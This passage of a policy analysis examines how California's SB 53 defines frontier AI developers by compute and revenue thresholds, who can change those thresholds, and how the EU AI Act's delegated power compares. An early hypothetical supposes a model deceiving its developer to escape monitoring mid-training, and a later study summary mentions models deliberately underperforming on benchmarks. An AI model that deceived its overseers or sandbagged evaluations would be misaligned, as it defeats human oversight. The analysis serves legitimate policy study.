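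The advantage is smaller for a model near the threshold. Suppose a developer plans 8 × 10^25 operations of initial training, then adds 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10^26 operations, which is 10 per cent above the threshold, so the finished model is a frontier model.

If the developer had planned both stages from the start, it would have known then that it was a frontier developer. But if it decided on the reinforcement learning only after a rival released a better model, it was not a frontier developer when initial training began, because it intended to stop at 8 × 10^25 operations.

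SB 53 does not make clear when the developer becomes a frontier developer. It might be when the developer begins the reinforcement learning, intending to pass the threshold. On a stricter reading, it is only when the running total exceeds 10^26 operations, two-thirds of the way through that stage. Suppose that halfway through, at 9.5 × 10^25 operations, the model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. The developer would have to report the incident within 15 days on the first reading but not on the second.

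The developer would at least know its status before releasing the model, in time to publish a transparency report. This partly satisfies the third factor, which mentions deployment as well as training.

The hard part of the calculation is deciding what to include. Casper and colleagues argue that developers should count all the computation a project uses, including abandoned training runs and any "teacher" model whose outputs help train the final one. They would exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, and resources that others have made freely available. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends leaving out abandoned runs, but Casper and colleagues regard that exclusion as a loophole.

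These choices can change the result. Suppose the developer also spent 2.5 × 10^25 operations on abandoned runs, and that 1.5 × 10^25 of the reinforcement learning operations were used only to teach the model to refuse dangerous requests. Suppose too that the training steps made up 60 per cent of the reinforcement learning, as in the earlier example.

| What the developer counts | Total operations | Above 10^26? |
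|---|---|---|
| Both stages in full | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Both stages, but only the training steps of the reinforcement learning | 9.8 × 10^25 | No |
| Both stages, without the refusal training | 9.5 × 10^25 | No |
| Both stages and the abandoned runs | 1.35 × 10^26 | Yes |

SB 53's wording best supports counting all the compute used in both stages. The law has no exemption for safety work, and the singular "run" in "the original training run" probably excludes abandoned attempts. If abandoned runs did count, the developer would have reached 1.05 × 10^26 operations by the end of initial training, before it decided to do any reinforcement learning.

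Companies may also split the training of a model. Suppose one company does the initial training and an unrelated company does the reinforcement learning, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26 operations. If neither company has used more than 10^26 operations itself, probably neither is a frontier developer. Casper and colleagues would close this gap by treating companies in a formal partnership as a single developer. SB 53 combines the revenue of affiliated companies but has no similar rule for computation.

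Outsiders would struggle to check any of these totals. A cloud provider can measure how much computing a customer bought, but it may not know how much of that went into this model rather than other experiments. If a developer uses its own data centres, no cloud provider has even that figure. Researchers can estimate the computing used in initial training if the developer publishes the number of parameters and tokens, but they would also need details of the reinforcement learning. If the true total were 1.1 × 10^26 operations, an estimate 10 per cent too low would put the model at 9.9 × 10^25 and out of scope. Outsiders also cannot readily check how much computing the developer intended to use when training began.

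The revenue threshold does better on these factors. By January a company knows its revenue for the preceding year. Outsiders can check a listed company's accounts, but they would usually need access to a private company's records.

Changing the computation rule to satisfy one factor would often make it worse on another. If the Department recommended counting only initial training, as Heim and Koessler prefer, the developer could predict its status from its original plan, and outsiders would have less to check. But the definition would miss this model, whose initial training used 8 × 10^25 operations, and cover one that used 1.05 × 10^26 in initial training and nothing afterwards, even if the two were equally capable. Counting all the computation used in the project would fix that problem and make evasion harder, but it would require detailed records and leave the developer unsure of its total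 until late in the project.

Frequent updates cause a similar difficulty. Casper and colleagues suggest revising thresholds and accounting standards as often as every quarter. That would keep a definition close to the frontier, but a company starting a training run of several months could not know which threshold would apply when the run ended. Annual updates carry the same risk to a lesser degree.

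Subdivision (b) does not rank the factors. It applies the words "if possible" to earlier and simpler determinations but not to outside verification, which is at most a slight hint that the Legislature gave verification more weight. The most direct way to improve verification would be to require developers to publish their total computation and how they counted it. But SB 53 does not require transparency reports to include either, and adding them would create a new disclosure duty, which goes beyond the three definitions the Department must review.

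## Why only the Legislature can change the definitions

The Department's recommendations have no legal effect of their own. The figures of 10^26 operations and $500 million are in a statute, section 22757.11 of the Business and Professions Code, and only another statute can change them. (California's voters can also pass statutes by ballot initiative, though an initiative on this subject is unlikely.) Section 22757.14(c) requires the Department to report its recommendations to the Legislature. Nothing in the section gives the Department rulemaking power, which is authority to issue regulations that bind like law.

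Only the Legislature can change the definitions, but descriptions of SB 53 are sometimes unclear about this. Regulatory Oversight (2025), a blog by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, writes that the act requires the Department "to update the law", though it correctly explains later in the same paragraph that the Legislature must approve and adopt any update.

The liberal-construction clause near the end of SB 53 would not be enough to give an agency an implied power to change the definitions. The clause requires the act to be construed liberally "to effectuate its purposes", and an out-of-date threshold arguably defeats those purposes. But reading "make recommendations" as "adopt regulations" would go beyond liberal construction, particularly as the bill uses "adopt regulations" elsewhere to grant that power.

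Section 22757.13, immediately before the Department's section, says that the Office of Emergency Services "may adopt regulations" designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for California's incident reporting rules. The federal standard must be at least substantially equivalent to California's and be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. Suppose Congress required developers to report dangerous incidents within ten days. The Office could designate that law, and a developer could then declare that it would follow the federal rules to comply with California's. After that, breaking the federal rules would also violate SB 53. If Congress later weakened the federal rules so much that they no longer met the conditions for designation, the Office would have to revoke its regulation.

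So the drafters knew how to let a state office change developers' obligations without a new vote, and they attached conditions when they did. But the Office's power is smaller than a power to change the definitions would be, because it affects how a developer complies, not whether the law covers it.

The bill's history supports the same reading. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General redefine covered developers, but legislators removed that power. In *Bagley v. City of Manhattan Beach* (1976), the California Supreme Court relied on less direct evidence of this kind. It concluded that the Legislature wanted city councils to set salaries in certain cities, partly because the Legislature had repeatedly refused to pass bills letting arbitrators do so.

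### Whether the constitution required it

The delegation doctrine limits how far a legislature can pass its lawmaking power to someone else. If California's constitution prohibited the Legislature from delegating the power to change the definitions, the removal of that power would tell us little about what legislators wanted.

The leading case is *Kugler v. Yocum*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1968. Residents of Alhambra, a city next to Los Angeles, had gathered signatures for an ordinance guaranteeing their firefighters at least the average of what the City and the County of Los Angeles paid. Alhambra's council refused to adopt the ordinance or put it to a vote, arguing that it would give the council's power over wages to officials in Los Angeles, whose decisions Alhambra could not predict or control.

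The court started from the rule that the power "to change a law of the state" belongs to the Legislature, which can't delegate it. That seems to rule out any agency power over SB 53's numbers, but the court also said that a legislature can leave officials to fill in the details once it has set a policy and a primary standard. The legislature must resolve the "truly fundamental issues" itself and make sure that others carry out its decisions properly. Courts should intervene only if there is "a total abdication" of legislative power.

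Alhambra's ordinance easily passed this test. The city's voters would make the fundamental decision that local firefighters should earn as much as those in Los Angeles. Looking up the Los Angeles figures each January would only carry out that decision. The court also saw a safeguard in the arrangement, because Los Angeles had as much reason as Alhambra to avoid overpaying firefighters. It thought protection against arbitrary results mattered more than detailed written standards, which are one way to provide that protection.

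*Kugler* also approved formulas that depend on outside events, such as wages that rise with the cost of living, as long as the body supplying the figures can be expected to do so reasonably. The Legislature could therefore have tied the $500 million threshold to a federal inflation index, which would have required no agency judgment and no annual bill.

A later case tested a much broader grant of power. California law allows compulsory mediation between a farm employer and a union that have never agreed on a contract. If mediation fails, the mediator writes the terms, and the Agricultural Labor Relations Board can make them binding. The Board imposed such a contract on Gerawan Farming, which challenged the law. The Court of Appeal agreed with the company that the mediator was creating employment terms with the force of law "without any definite policy direction, goal or standard", and that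 the law lacked adequate procedural safeguards.

The California Supreme Court disagreed in 2017, holding that the law did not unconstitutionally delegate legislative power, according to Justia's summary of *Gerawan Farming, Inc. v. Agricultural Labor Relations Board*. *Court set incredibly easy standard in agricultural labor dispute case*, a Daily Journal column critical of the ruling's approach to equal protection, reports the court's reasoning that the Legislature had made the fundamental decision to authorize compulsory arbitration and had left the Board and its mediators to carry it out. Earlier in the *Gerawan* opinion, the court describes the factors that guide a mediator's discretion, including pay at comparable farms and firms and, if the employer says it can't afford the union's demands, the employer's finances.

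A power to update SB 53's thresholds would be easier to defend than the mediator's power. The mediator wrote an entire contract for one company, whereas an agency updating the computation threshold would choose a number that applied to everyone. The Legislature has already decided that developers at the frontier must disclose how they manage catastrophic risk, and Section 22757.14 sets an aim for each definition and lists five factors to weigh. If the Legislature replaced "make recommendations" with "adopt regulations" and changed nothing else in the section, the result would probably survive a challenge under *Kugler* and *Gerawan*.

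The best ground for a challenge would be the ambiguity in "frontier", because an agency that chose between the two readings would arguably be settling a fundamental issue. Leaving that choice to an agency would still probably not be a total abdication, and the Legislature could remove the doubt by adding a sentence that says which reading it meant.

Even if an official had valid power to set a threshold by regulation, a company could still contest the particular threshold chosen. *Kugler* notes that an official can't issue a rule that isn't reasonably necessary to the purposes of the statute.

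The limit on the Department is therefore the Legislature's choice. A year earlier, both houses had passed SB 1047, which required regulations on its computation thresholds. This suggests that legislators didn't think the constitution prohibited such regulations.

### What happens to the report

Section 22757.14(c) requires the Department to submit the report under California's *Government Code section 9795*, which sets a general procedure for agency reports. The Department must file electronic copies with the Secretary of the Senate, the Chief Clerk of the Assembly and the Legislative Counsel, the Legislature's legal drafting office. It must also post the report on its website and send every member a summary of at most one page. Members receive the full report only if they ask for it. Each house then records the report's arrival in its journal.

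Section 9795 does not require the Legislature to hold a hearing, vote or reply after it receives a report. The California State Assembly lists the reports it receives in its *Record of State and Local Agency Reports Received*. One entry from December 2024 is California State University's annual report on sexual harassment, which the Assembly passed to its committees on public safety and higher education. The next entry is a report from the Salinas Police Department. A recommendation to change the scope of SB 53 would go into the same log, and a committee would then have to take an interest in it.

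If the Legislature passes no bill in response to the Department's recommendation, the present definitions stay in force. The Department must assess the evidence again the following year and can repeat its recommendation, but it cannot force a vote. Any legislator can introduce a bill with different thresholds at any time, whether or not the Department has recommended them.

SB 53 requires two other annual reports, also starting from 1 January 2027. The Office of Emergency Services must report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must do the same for reports from employees. Both reports must be anonymized and aggregated. They go to the Governor as well as the Legislature, whereas section 22757.14(c) mentions only the Legislature for the Department's report.

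A late report would have even less effect on the law. SB 53 sets no penalty for the Department and no substitute definition if it misses the date. Someone with a sufficient interest might ask a court to order the Department to file, as in *Kugler*, where residents won an order compelling the council to call an election. But such an order would presumably require only that the Department do its review. It would not dictate the recommendations or oblige the Legislature to adopt them. The main effect of a delay would be lost time in the legislative year.

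### How long the duty lasts

SB 53 requires the review "annually thereafter" and gives no final year. Section 10231.5 of the Government Code (California Legislature, *California § 10231.5*, 2010) seems at first to supply one. It provides that a bill requiring a state agency to report to the Legislature "shall include" a provision ending the requirement within four years. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, so a four-year limit would end the duty by 1 January 2030, after three or four reports.

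Section 10231.5 governs what goes into a bill and doesn't repeal anything itself. It usually results in an express repeal clause. California Globe quotes one from a 2025 bill, which says that "pursuant to Section 10231.5" the section containing it "is repealed on January 1, 2031". SB 53 has no such clause. The Legislative Counsel leaves out the repeal if the person requesting the bill says to.

Drafters who want a permanent report sometimes make that explicit too. For example, section 4216.23 of the California Government Code requires a state board to report every year "notwithstanding Section 10231.5". SB 53 lacks this wording as well, so it's unclear from the text whether someone asked for a permanent duty or the drafters overlooked the rule. Either way, SB 53 is the later and more specific statute, and it uses the word "annually" with no provision for the Department to stop.

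State administrators treat the duty as open-ended. California's register of agency reports lists 13 due dates for it, from 1 January 2027 to 1 January 2039. The register cannot create or end a legal duty, and 2039 is probably just the last date it happens to list.

Reporting duties can outlive their usefulness. The California Law Revision Commission's *Obsolete Reporting Requirements* (2002) proposed amending or repealing more than 270 sections of law, mainly to eliminate reports that no longer served a purpose. If future legislators lose interest in the annual review, they will have to pass a bill to end it.

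### From a report to a new threshold

The new Legislature convenes on 7 December 2026, according to the California State Assembly. The *Legislative Calendar* of CCWC, a workers' compensation coalition, lists 4 January 2027 as the day members return. A report filed on the last permitted day would reach members three days before they resumed work.

The two houses set most bill deadlines in their joint rules, as the California Budget & Policy Center's *State budget process and legislative process key activities and deadlines* explains, so the dates change from year to year. The California Legislature's *2025 Tentative Legislative Calendar* (2024) shows the pattern for an odd-numbered year. Members had until 24 January to send drafting requests to the Legislative Counsel and until 21 February to introduce bills. A bill had to pass its first house by 6 June and the second by 12 September. The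 Governor had until 12 October to sign or veto it.

On that pattern, a legislator who wanted to act on the Department's report would have about three weeks to request a bill and seven to introduce it. After the February deadline, members can still rewrite a bill that is already moving. SB 53 itself acquired the annual review this way on 5 September 2025, the last day for floor amendments. A report that arrived in April could still lead to a new threshold that year if a member had a suitable bill to amend.

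An ordinary bill signed in the autumn of 2027 would take effect on 1 January 2028. An urgency statute takes effect as soon as it is enacted, but it needs a two-thirds vote in each house. The California Legislature's *AB 1585* (2010), which created the four-year rule on reports, was an urgency statute.

The delay is longer when measured from the evidence. The Department's cutoff for public input to the first review was 1 June 2026, 19 months before an ordinary bill could take effect. If the computation used for the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, it rises about 13 times in that period:

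$$5^{19/12} \approx 12.8$$

The table below compares this with faster routes, including a regulation of the kind SB 1047 would have required. It assumes the regulation takes effect the day the Department's report is due, which is optimistic, and the Governor signs the urgency statute halfway through 2027.

| Route | New threshold takes effect | Months after 1 June 2026 | Growth in training computation |
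|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 1 January 2027 | 7 | 2.6 times |
| Urgency statute | 1 July 2027 | 13 | 5.7 times |
| Ordinary statute | 1 January 2028 | 19 | 13 times |

Suppose the largest training run in June 2026 used 10^27 operations, and the Department wanted the threshold to be a fifth of that, or 2 × 10^26. If the largest run grew fivefold a year, it would use about 1.3 × 10^28 operations by January 2028, about 64 times the new threshold. The Department could allow for this growth by recommending a fifth of the largest run expected in January 2028, or about 2.6 × 10^27. But if growth stopped, that threshold would be higher than any model had reached, and the law would cover no new models.

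The effect of delay depends on whether the threshold is too low or too high. While a bill to raise it is pending, the old figure still covers the leading models, and the burden falls on companies behind them that the new one would exempt. But if developers learned to build a dangerous model with 6 × 10^25 operations, such models would remain outside SB 53 until the Legislature lowered the threshold.

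### Whether an agency should have the power

Before SB 53 took its final form, Mackenzie Arnold and Sarah Bernardo of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, made a detailed case for flexible definitions. In comments to Governor Newsom's expert group, written in a personal capacity, they called updating "perhaps the most important element of an AI policy" (Arnold and Bernardo, 2025, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*). They argued that any fixed threshold will go out of date by default, perhaps covering too much and too little at once, so updates should be quick, regular and easy.

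They also predicted that legislators would leave updating out of California's AI bills unless someone championed it. As an example, they said the final draft of SB 1047 had no updating beyond an adjustment for inflation. That claim was wrong, since the bill as passed required yearly regulations on the computation thresholds. Their prediction was half right about SB 53, which has a regular review but no quick or easy way to act on it.

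Opponents of letting an agency update the definitions worry most about overreach. An agency might use a law on catastrophic risk to regulate everyday chatbots, or lower a threshold until it covered hundreds of models instead of a few. Arnold and Bernardo would guard against this with a purpose clause, a provision stating what later updates may and may not cover. One of their examples limits updates to models that are the most advanced in at least one domain or that substantially increase a named risk. Another requires the regulator to exclude models it confidently believes pose little or no material risk.

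Courts can enforce a purpose clause, but it works better at keeping an agency from regulating a different subject than at limiting how far the agency moves a threshold. An agency could cut the computation threshold tenfold and still claim in good faith to be addressing catastrophic risk. A numerical limit would be firmer. For instance, the Legislature could let an agency raise or lower the threshold by no more than a factor of three each year and keep larger changes for itself. This fits Arnold and Bernardo's broader advice to constrain the updater's options.

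They acknowledge that companies also need to plan, and propose a fixed procedure with reviews at predictable intervals, set criteria, and notice and a chance to comment before anything changes. Changing the definitions by legislation does not clearly give companies more certainty. A bill is public for months, but members can amend it until its last week in a house, and a company might have less than 12 weeks between the Governor's signature and the date the new threshold takes effect.

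The objection about expertise is harder to answer in California's case. Arnold and Bernardo want a "competent updater" with enough staff, data and outside advice. SB 53 gave the review to a department that mainly oversees information technology projects. More money and specialists would help, but until the department has them, there is good reason to limit it to advising. The Legislature can disregard a poorly reasoned recommendation, but a poorly reasoned regulation would bind developers until someone repealed it or a court struck it down.

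Legislators are not experts in training computation. *Kugler* quotes a 1917 decision on the growing need to entrust complex public business to departments and boards, and concludes that legislative bodies lack the resources and expertise to deal with every minor question. Whether SB 53's thresholds are minor is debatable. Raising the computation threshold from 10^26 to 1.2 × 10^26 looks like a detail, but raising it to 10^28 could exempt most of the industry from the law.

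Democratic accountability is a strong reason to leave large changes to the Legislature, because elected members should decide in a public vote who has to obey a law with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It is a weaker reason for routine changes, because the Legislature can overrule a regulation by statute at any time. Legislators can also escape accountability for inaction, because if a committee never takes up the Department's recommendation, the old threshold remains without any member having voted to keep it.

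SB 53 has several of the safeguards that Arnold and Bernardo proposed for an agency with power to update, including set criteria, outside input and a fixed annual date. A limited power to adjust the computation threshold would need little more than a cap on each change and a better-equipped Department. The case for letting the Department choose what to measure is much weaker, because replacing computation with a test of capabilities, or revenue with spending, could change which companies the law is meant to reach, and the Legislature has good reason to keep that decision.

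## The European Union's power to amend its compute threshold

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of California's. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can change that figure without a new law. California's Legislature did not give the Department this kind of power. The Commission has had it since the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. By December 2026 that was 28 months, long enough to compare what the Act allows with what the Commission has done.

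### A presumption that a company can rebut

The AI Act regulates providers, the companies that put "general-purpose AI models" on the EU market, a category close to SB 53's foundation models. Providers of systemic-risk models must also evaluate these models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Act has no counterpart to SB 53's revenue test, so a small company with a systemic-risk model has the same extra duties as a large one.

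Under *Article 51* of the Act, a model belongs to this group if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. If a provider trains a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that the model has such capabilities, but the provider can try to prove otherwise, an opportunity that SB 53 does not give developers.

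The definition also settles whether "frontier" means the leading models of the day or every model above some level of danger, a question that SB 53 leaves open. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission rejects a fixed level of capabilities and expects the level that counts as high-impact to change as capabilities increase and risks evolve. The 10^25 threshold is therefore a proxy for a changing level, and it becomes less accurate each year that the Commission doesn't update it.

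*Recital 111*, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the AI Act's binding articles, calls the compute figure an "initial threshold" that should change with technology and industry. It also says that thresholds and benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. California's five factors include no such test. The recital also counts the computation used to generate synthetic training data, which SB 53 does not mention.

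### What the Commission may change

Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds, and to supplement benchmarks and indicators, "when necessary" for the thresholds to reflect the state of the art. Through a delegated act, the Commission can amend or supplement non-essential parts of a law if that law gives it the power to do so. Benchmarks are standard tests of ability. Indicators can be broader, such as the number of people a model may affect (Recital 111).

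The article gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that might require an update. As in California, better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold and cheaper computing is a reason to raise it, so the Commission has to decide which matters more.

In its published answers to questions about the Act, the European Commission says it could adjust the threshold's value, add other thresholds, or both. For example, it could raise the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 and add a test-score threshold to cover smaller models that match the leading ones. Removing computation from Article 51 altogether would be harder to justify, because the Commission's power is to "amend" thresholds and "supplement" benchmarks. California's Department has more freedom because it can recommend any replacement.

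Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows the legislature to delegate power over only the "non-essential elements" of a law, and requires the law to explicitly define the objectives, content, scope and duration of that power. The EU's Court of Justice treats an element as essential if adopting it requires political choices that belong to the legislature. This resembles California's rule that legislators must resolve the fundamental issues themselves.

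The Commission could very probably raise the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 lawfully. The legislators decided that the most advanced models should carry extra duties, called the number provisional and set an aim for the Commission's updates. A delegated act that exempted every company with less than €500 million in revenue would be much more doubtful. It would exempt smaller companies from the rules on systemic risk, a policy the legislators left out of Article 51. A revenue cutoff is also neither a threshold for high-impact capabilities nor a better way to measure them.

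The law firm Pinsent Masons reads Article 51(3) as a statutory duty to update the thresholds when necessary. The word "shall" supports this, but the duty would be hard to enforce. In 2015, in a case brought by Sweden, the EU's General Court held that the Commission had acted unlawfully by failing to adopt delegated acts on hormone-disrupting chemicals, which a regulation required by 13 December 2013. Article 51(3) has no deadline, so a government that sued over the compute threshold would first have to persuade the court that an update had become necessary.

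### How a delegated act becomes law

Article 97 of the EU AI Act sets out the procedure for adopting delegated acts. Before adopting one, the Commission must consult experts designated by each member state, but it does not need their consent. The Commission also normally publishes a draft for four weeks of public comment, though Article 97 does not mention this.

The Commission must notify the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments of the 27 member states, as soon as it adopts the act. They then have three months to object, and an objection from either one stops the act. Under Article 290, Parliament can object only by a majority of all its members (361 of 720), so an absence has the same effect as a vote against objecting. The Council needs a qualified majority of governments. Neither body can rewrite the act. If the Commission chose 10^26 and Parliament preferred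 5 × 10^25, Parliament could only accept 10^26 or object and keep the old figure.

If neither the European Parliament nor the Council objects within three months, the delegated act enters into force without a vote. Either body can extend that period by another three months. They can also end it early if both tell the Commission that they will not object.

Suppose the Commission began consulting on a new threshold on 1 February 2027 and adopted the act on 1 April. If nobody objected or asked for more time, the new figure could apply from early July, five months after the consultation began. An extension would delay that until October. Two months is quick for a consultation, and this schedule assumes that the Commission's staff had already chosen a number.

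The delegation lasts five years, until 1 August 2029. By about 1 November 2028, the Commission must report on how it has used the power. The delegation then renews automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the Council opposes this by around 1 May 2029, three months before the period ends.

Parliament or the Council can also revoke the power at any time. Revocation takes effect the day after the decision is published in the EU's Official Journal, or on a later date specified in the decision, but it does not cancel delegated acts already in force. If Parliament let a threshold of 10^27 take effect and later regretted it, revoking the power would leave 10^27 in place. Restoring the old figure would then require new legislation, which normally begins with a proposal from the Commission.

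### Moving a single model in or out

The Commission can also change the Act's coverage without amending the threshold, because *Article 52* lets it decide on individual models. A provider can argue that its model does not belong in the systemic-risk group, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold.

A company that plans a training run of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 2027 must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will exceed the threshold, even if the leading models use a hundred times as much by then. The Commission expects providers to estimate the total before the main run starts, so the notice may be due before any training. The company must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain the method.

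The company can attach arguments that its model will not have high-impact capabilities. Its best evidence would be benchmark results, or forecasts based on smaller versions of the model, showing that it will perform far below the leading models. The burden of proof is on the company, whose arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission considers how far the computation exceeds the threshold, so a model at 1.5 × 10^25 has a stronger case than one at 10^27. Promising safety measures, such as filters that block dangerous requests, does not help the company's case, because the Commission regards them as ways of managing risks that the model still has.

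The company's duties continue while the Commission considers its arguments. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end when it informs the company. The company must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, for instance because a new round of reinforcement learning makes the model much stronger.

The rebuttal can therefore partly substitute for a higher threshold. But under Article 52 a provider must show that its model is "exceptionally" free of systemic risk despite meeting the threshold condition. If dozens of models with ordinary abilities exceed 10^25 FLOP, exceptions become the usual case, and the Commission has to review each one separately. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the staff of the Commission's evaluation unit at 36 in July 2026. A higher threshold would exclude many of these models at once and let the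 staff focus on the strongest ones.

The Commission can designate a model as a systemic-risk model even if it falls below the compute threshold. For example, a company might use an unusually efficient method to train a model with only 8 × 10^24 FLOP that matches the leading models on tests of reasoning and programming. If the Commission designates that model, the extra duties begin when the company learns of the decision.

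Annex XIII of the Act, as reproduced by Prighter, lists the criteria for designation. They include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, the computation used (or substitutes such as cost, time and energy), the types of input and output, test results, autonomy, access to tools and reach. Under the Annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact because of its reach once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The Commission can also amend these criteria by delegated act.

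The European Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a panel of independent scientists. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, the panel can issue an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions in Article 51. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members only in June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). Their fields include the measurement of computation, according to the Commission's description of the panel.

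The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months, but it must have new and objective reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

Designation partly answers the objection in Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047 that smaller, specialised models may be as dangerous as large ones. It can cover small models, but only if they are general-purpose, so it can't cover specialised ones. For example, the Commission's guidelines exclude a model trained with 10^24 FLOP solely to predict weather patterns. A model that could only design proteins would presumably be excluded too, even if it could help someone make a toxin.

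### What the Commission has done since 2024

The Commission began by researching how to tell which models are general-purpose and which pose systemic risks. Its in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, ran a pool of experts on these questions from September 2024 to June 2025 (European Commission, 2025). In October 2025, the Centre published six external studies, several of which are directly relevant to the power in Article 51(3).

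Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, examine computation as a stand-in for capability. The group includes Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the 2024 paper on compute thresholds. They propose adjusting the threshold over time, with regular reviews and continuing assessment by regulators and expert groups. Article 51(3) provides the power to do this but sets no schedule, so their proposal would add a regular review like California's.

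A companion study by Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, shows how a capability threshold might work. It combines a model's results on several benchmarks into one score, weighting them by principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the combination accounting for the most variation between models. The regulator would set the threshold by choosing a reference model, a political decision because it determines how many companies the rules cover. The study recommends updates every six months and measures against companies that deliberately make their models perform badly.

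Another study in the series, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, proposes a way to measure how widely people use a model, because some risks, such as bias, grow with use. By late 2025, the Commission had expert proposals for updating the computation threshold and for adding a benchmark and an indicator to it.

The Commission published its guidelines on general-purpose models on 18 July 2025. They address matters that SB 53 leaves open. An annex explains how to estimate training computation from either the hardware used or the model's design. The guidelines also set a level of computation above which a company that modifies someone else's model takes on duties of its own. They do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

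The guidelines also show that the Commission can set a number quickly when it doesn't need a delegated act. They treat 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model that generates language, images or video is general-purpose. The Commission had proposed a lower figure for public consultation, but raised it after deciding that the smallest models among its examples were unrepresentative because academics and non-profits had trained them for research. It published the higher figure eight weeks after the consultation closed. By contrast, the guidelines keep the systemic-risk threshold at 10^25 FLOP and refer in two footnotes to "the absence of a delegated act".

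A change to that threshold seemed close in July 2025. Bertuzzi (2025), a reporter for the news service MLex, wrote on 30 July that the Commission would brief member states on 18 September about its plans for an update. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, also supported a revision. The Commission preferred to keep the question separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital law.

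Eight months later it had still not committed itself. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026), Bertuzzi described the threshold as dating from 2023 and reported that tens of models would probably exceed it in the following months. He saw a conflict between keeping the rules up to date and keeping them predictable for companies.

The legislature could have changed the threshold itself in July 2026, when it amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI (Official Journal of the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). The Omnibus gave companies more time to prepare for the rules on high-risk AI systems, but according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, it did not suspend or defer the existing duties on general-purpose models. It also amended Article 97 to cover some new delegated powers, but left the power over the compute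 threshold and the figure of 10^25 unchanged.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, and the recipients reportedly included developers of some of the most advanced models. As of early December, the Commission appears not to have adopted a delegated act on the compute threshold or published a draft of one.

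This record weakens the claim that delegation keeps a law current. If the computation in the largest training runs grew fivefold a year, it grew about 43 times in the 28 months that the Commission had the power:

$$5^{28/12} \approx 43$$

The usual explanations for regulatory delay only partly fit. The Commission had research to draw on, two of the largest member states wanted a change, and Parliament and the Council had not blocked one, since there was no act for them to object to. The Commission may plausibly have wanted to keep the rules predictable, because companies were preparing for enforcement in August 2026 and changing the threshold before then would have disrupted their plans. It may also have thought that rebuttals would deal with the weaker models. Both are reasons the Commission might have been unwilling to amend the threshold even though it had the power to.

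As in California, delay in raising a threshold mainly burdens companies behind the frontier, though in the EU it also gives the regulator more work. The EU's record would be more worrying if the evidence had supported a lower threshold, because the regulator could then cover dangerous models below 10^25 only by designating them.

### Brussels and Sacramento compared

The times in the table run from the start of consultation in the EU and from the Department's report in California. They exclude the time officials spend gathering evidence beforehand.

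| | Brussels | Sacramento |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | The Legislature and the Governor; the Department advises |
| What may change | The threshold's value, additional thresholds, benchmarks and indicators, and the criteria for designation | Anything in the three definitions, including the revenue test |
| What triggers a change | The Commission's judgement that an update is necessary, with no fixed date | A legislator's bill; the Department must review the definitions every year |
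| Who can block it | Parliament or the Council, by voting to object within three to six months | Either house, by inaction or a vote; the Governor, by veto |
| Shortest realistic time | About five months | About six months with a two-thirds vote in each house, otherwise about twelve |
| Can one model be added or removed? | Yes, by designation or rebuttal | No, only by changing the definition for everyone |

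In theory, the Commission could act up to seven months faster than California could by ordinary statute, but that advantage is small compared with the 28 months in which the Commission did not use its power.

The effect of inaction matters more. Once the Commission adopts a new threshold, it takes effect unless a majority votes against it, whereas a recommendation in California needs majorities in both houses to become law. A technical update that few politicians care about would therefore probably succeed in the EU but could easily fail in California for lack of a sponsor.

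That advantage depends on the Commission initiating an amendment. California's law is stronger on this point because its review is compulsory. The Commission has no comparable duty to explain why it has left 10^25 in place, and its first scheduled report on its use of the power is due in late 2028. SB 1047 would have combined a yearly deadline with binding effect, which neither SB 53 nor the AI Act does.

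The Commission's power to designate individual models may prove the most useful difference from SB 53, because it does not depend on choosing the right compute threshold. If a developer trained a dangerous model with 6 × 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold would already cover it. The Commission could also designate a general-purpose model trained with a tenth as many operations if it matched the most advanced models. SB 53 would cover neither model. California would need to create a body to make such decisions, because SB 53 gives the Department no power to test or classify models and no unit like the Commission's 36-person team.

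## The first review and the evidence before it in 2026

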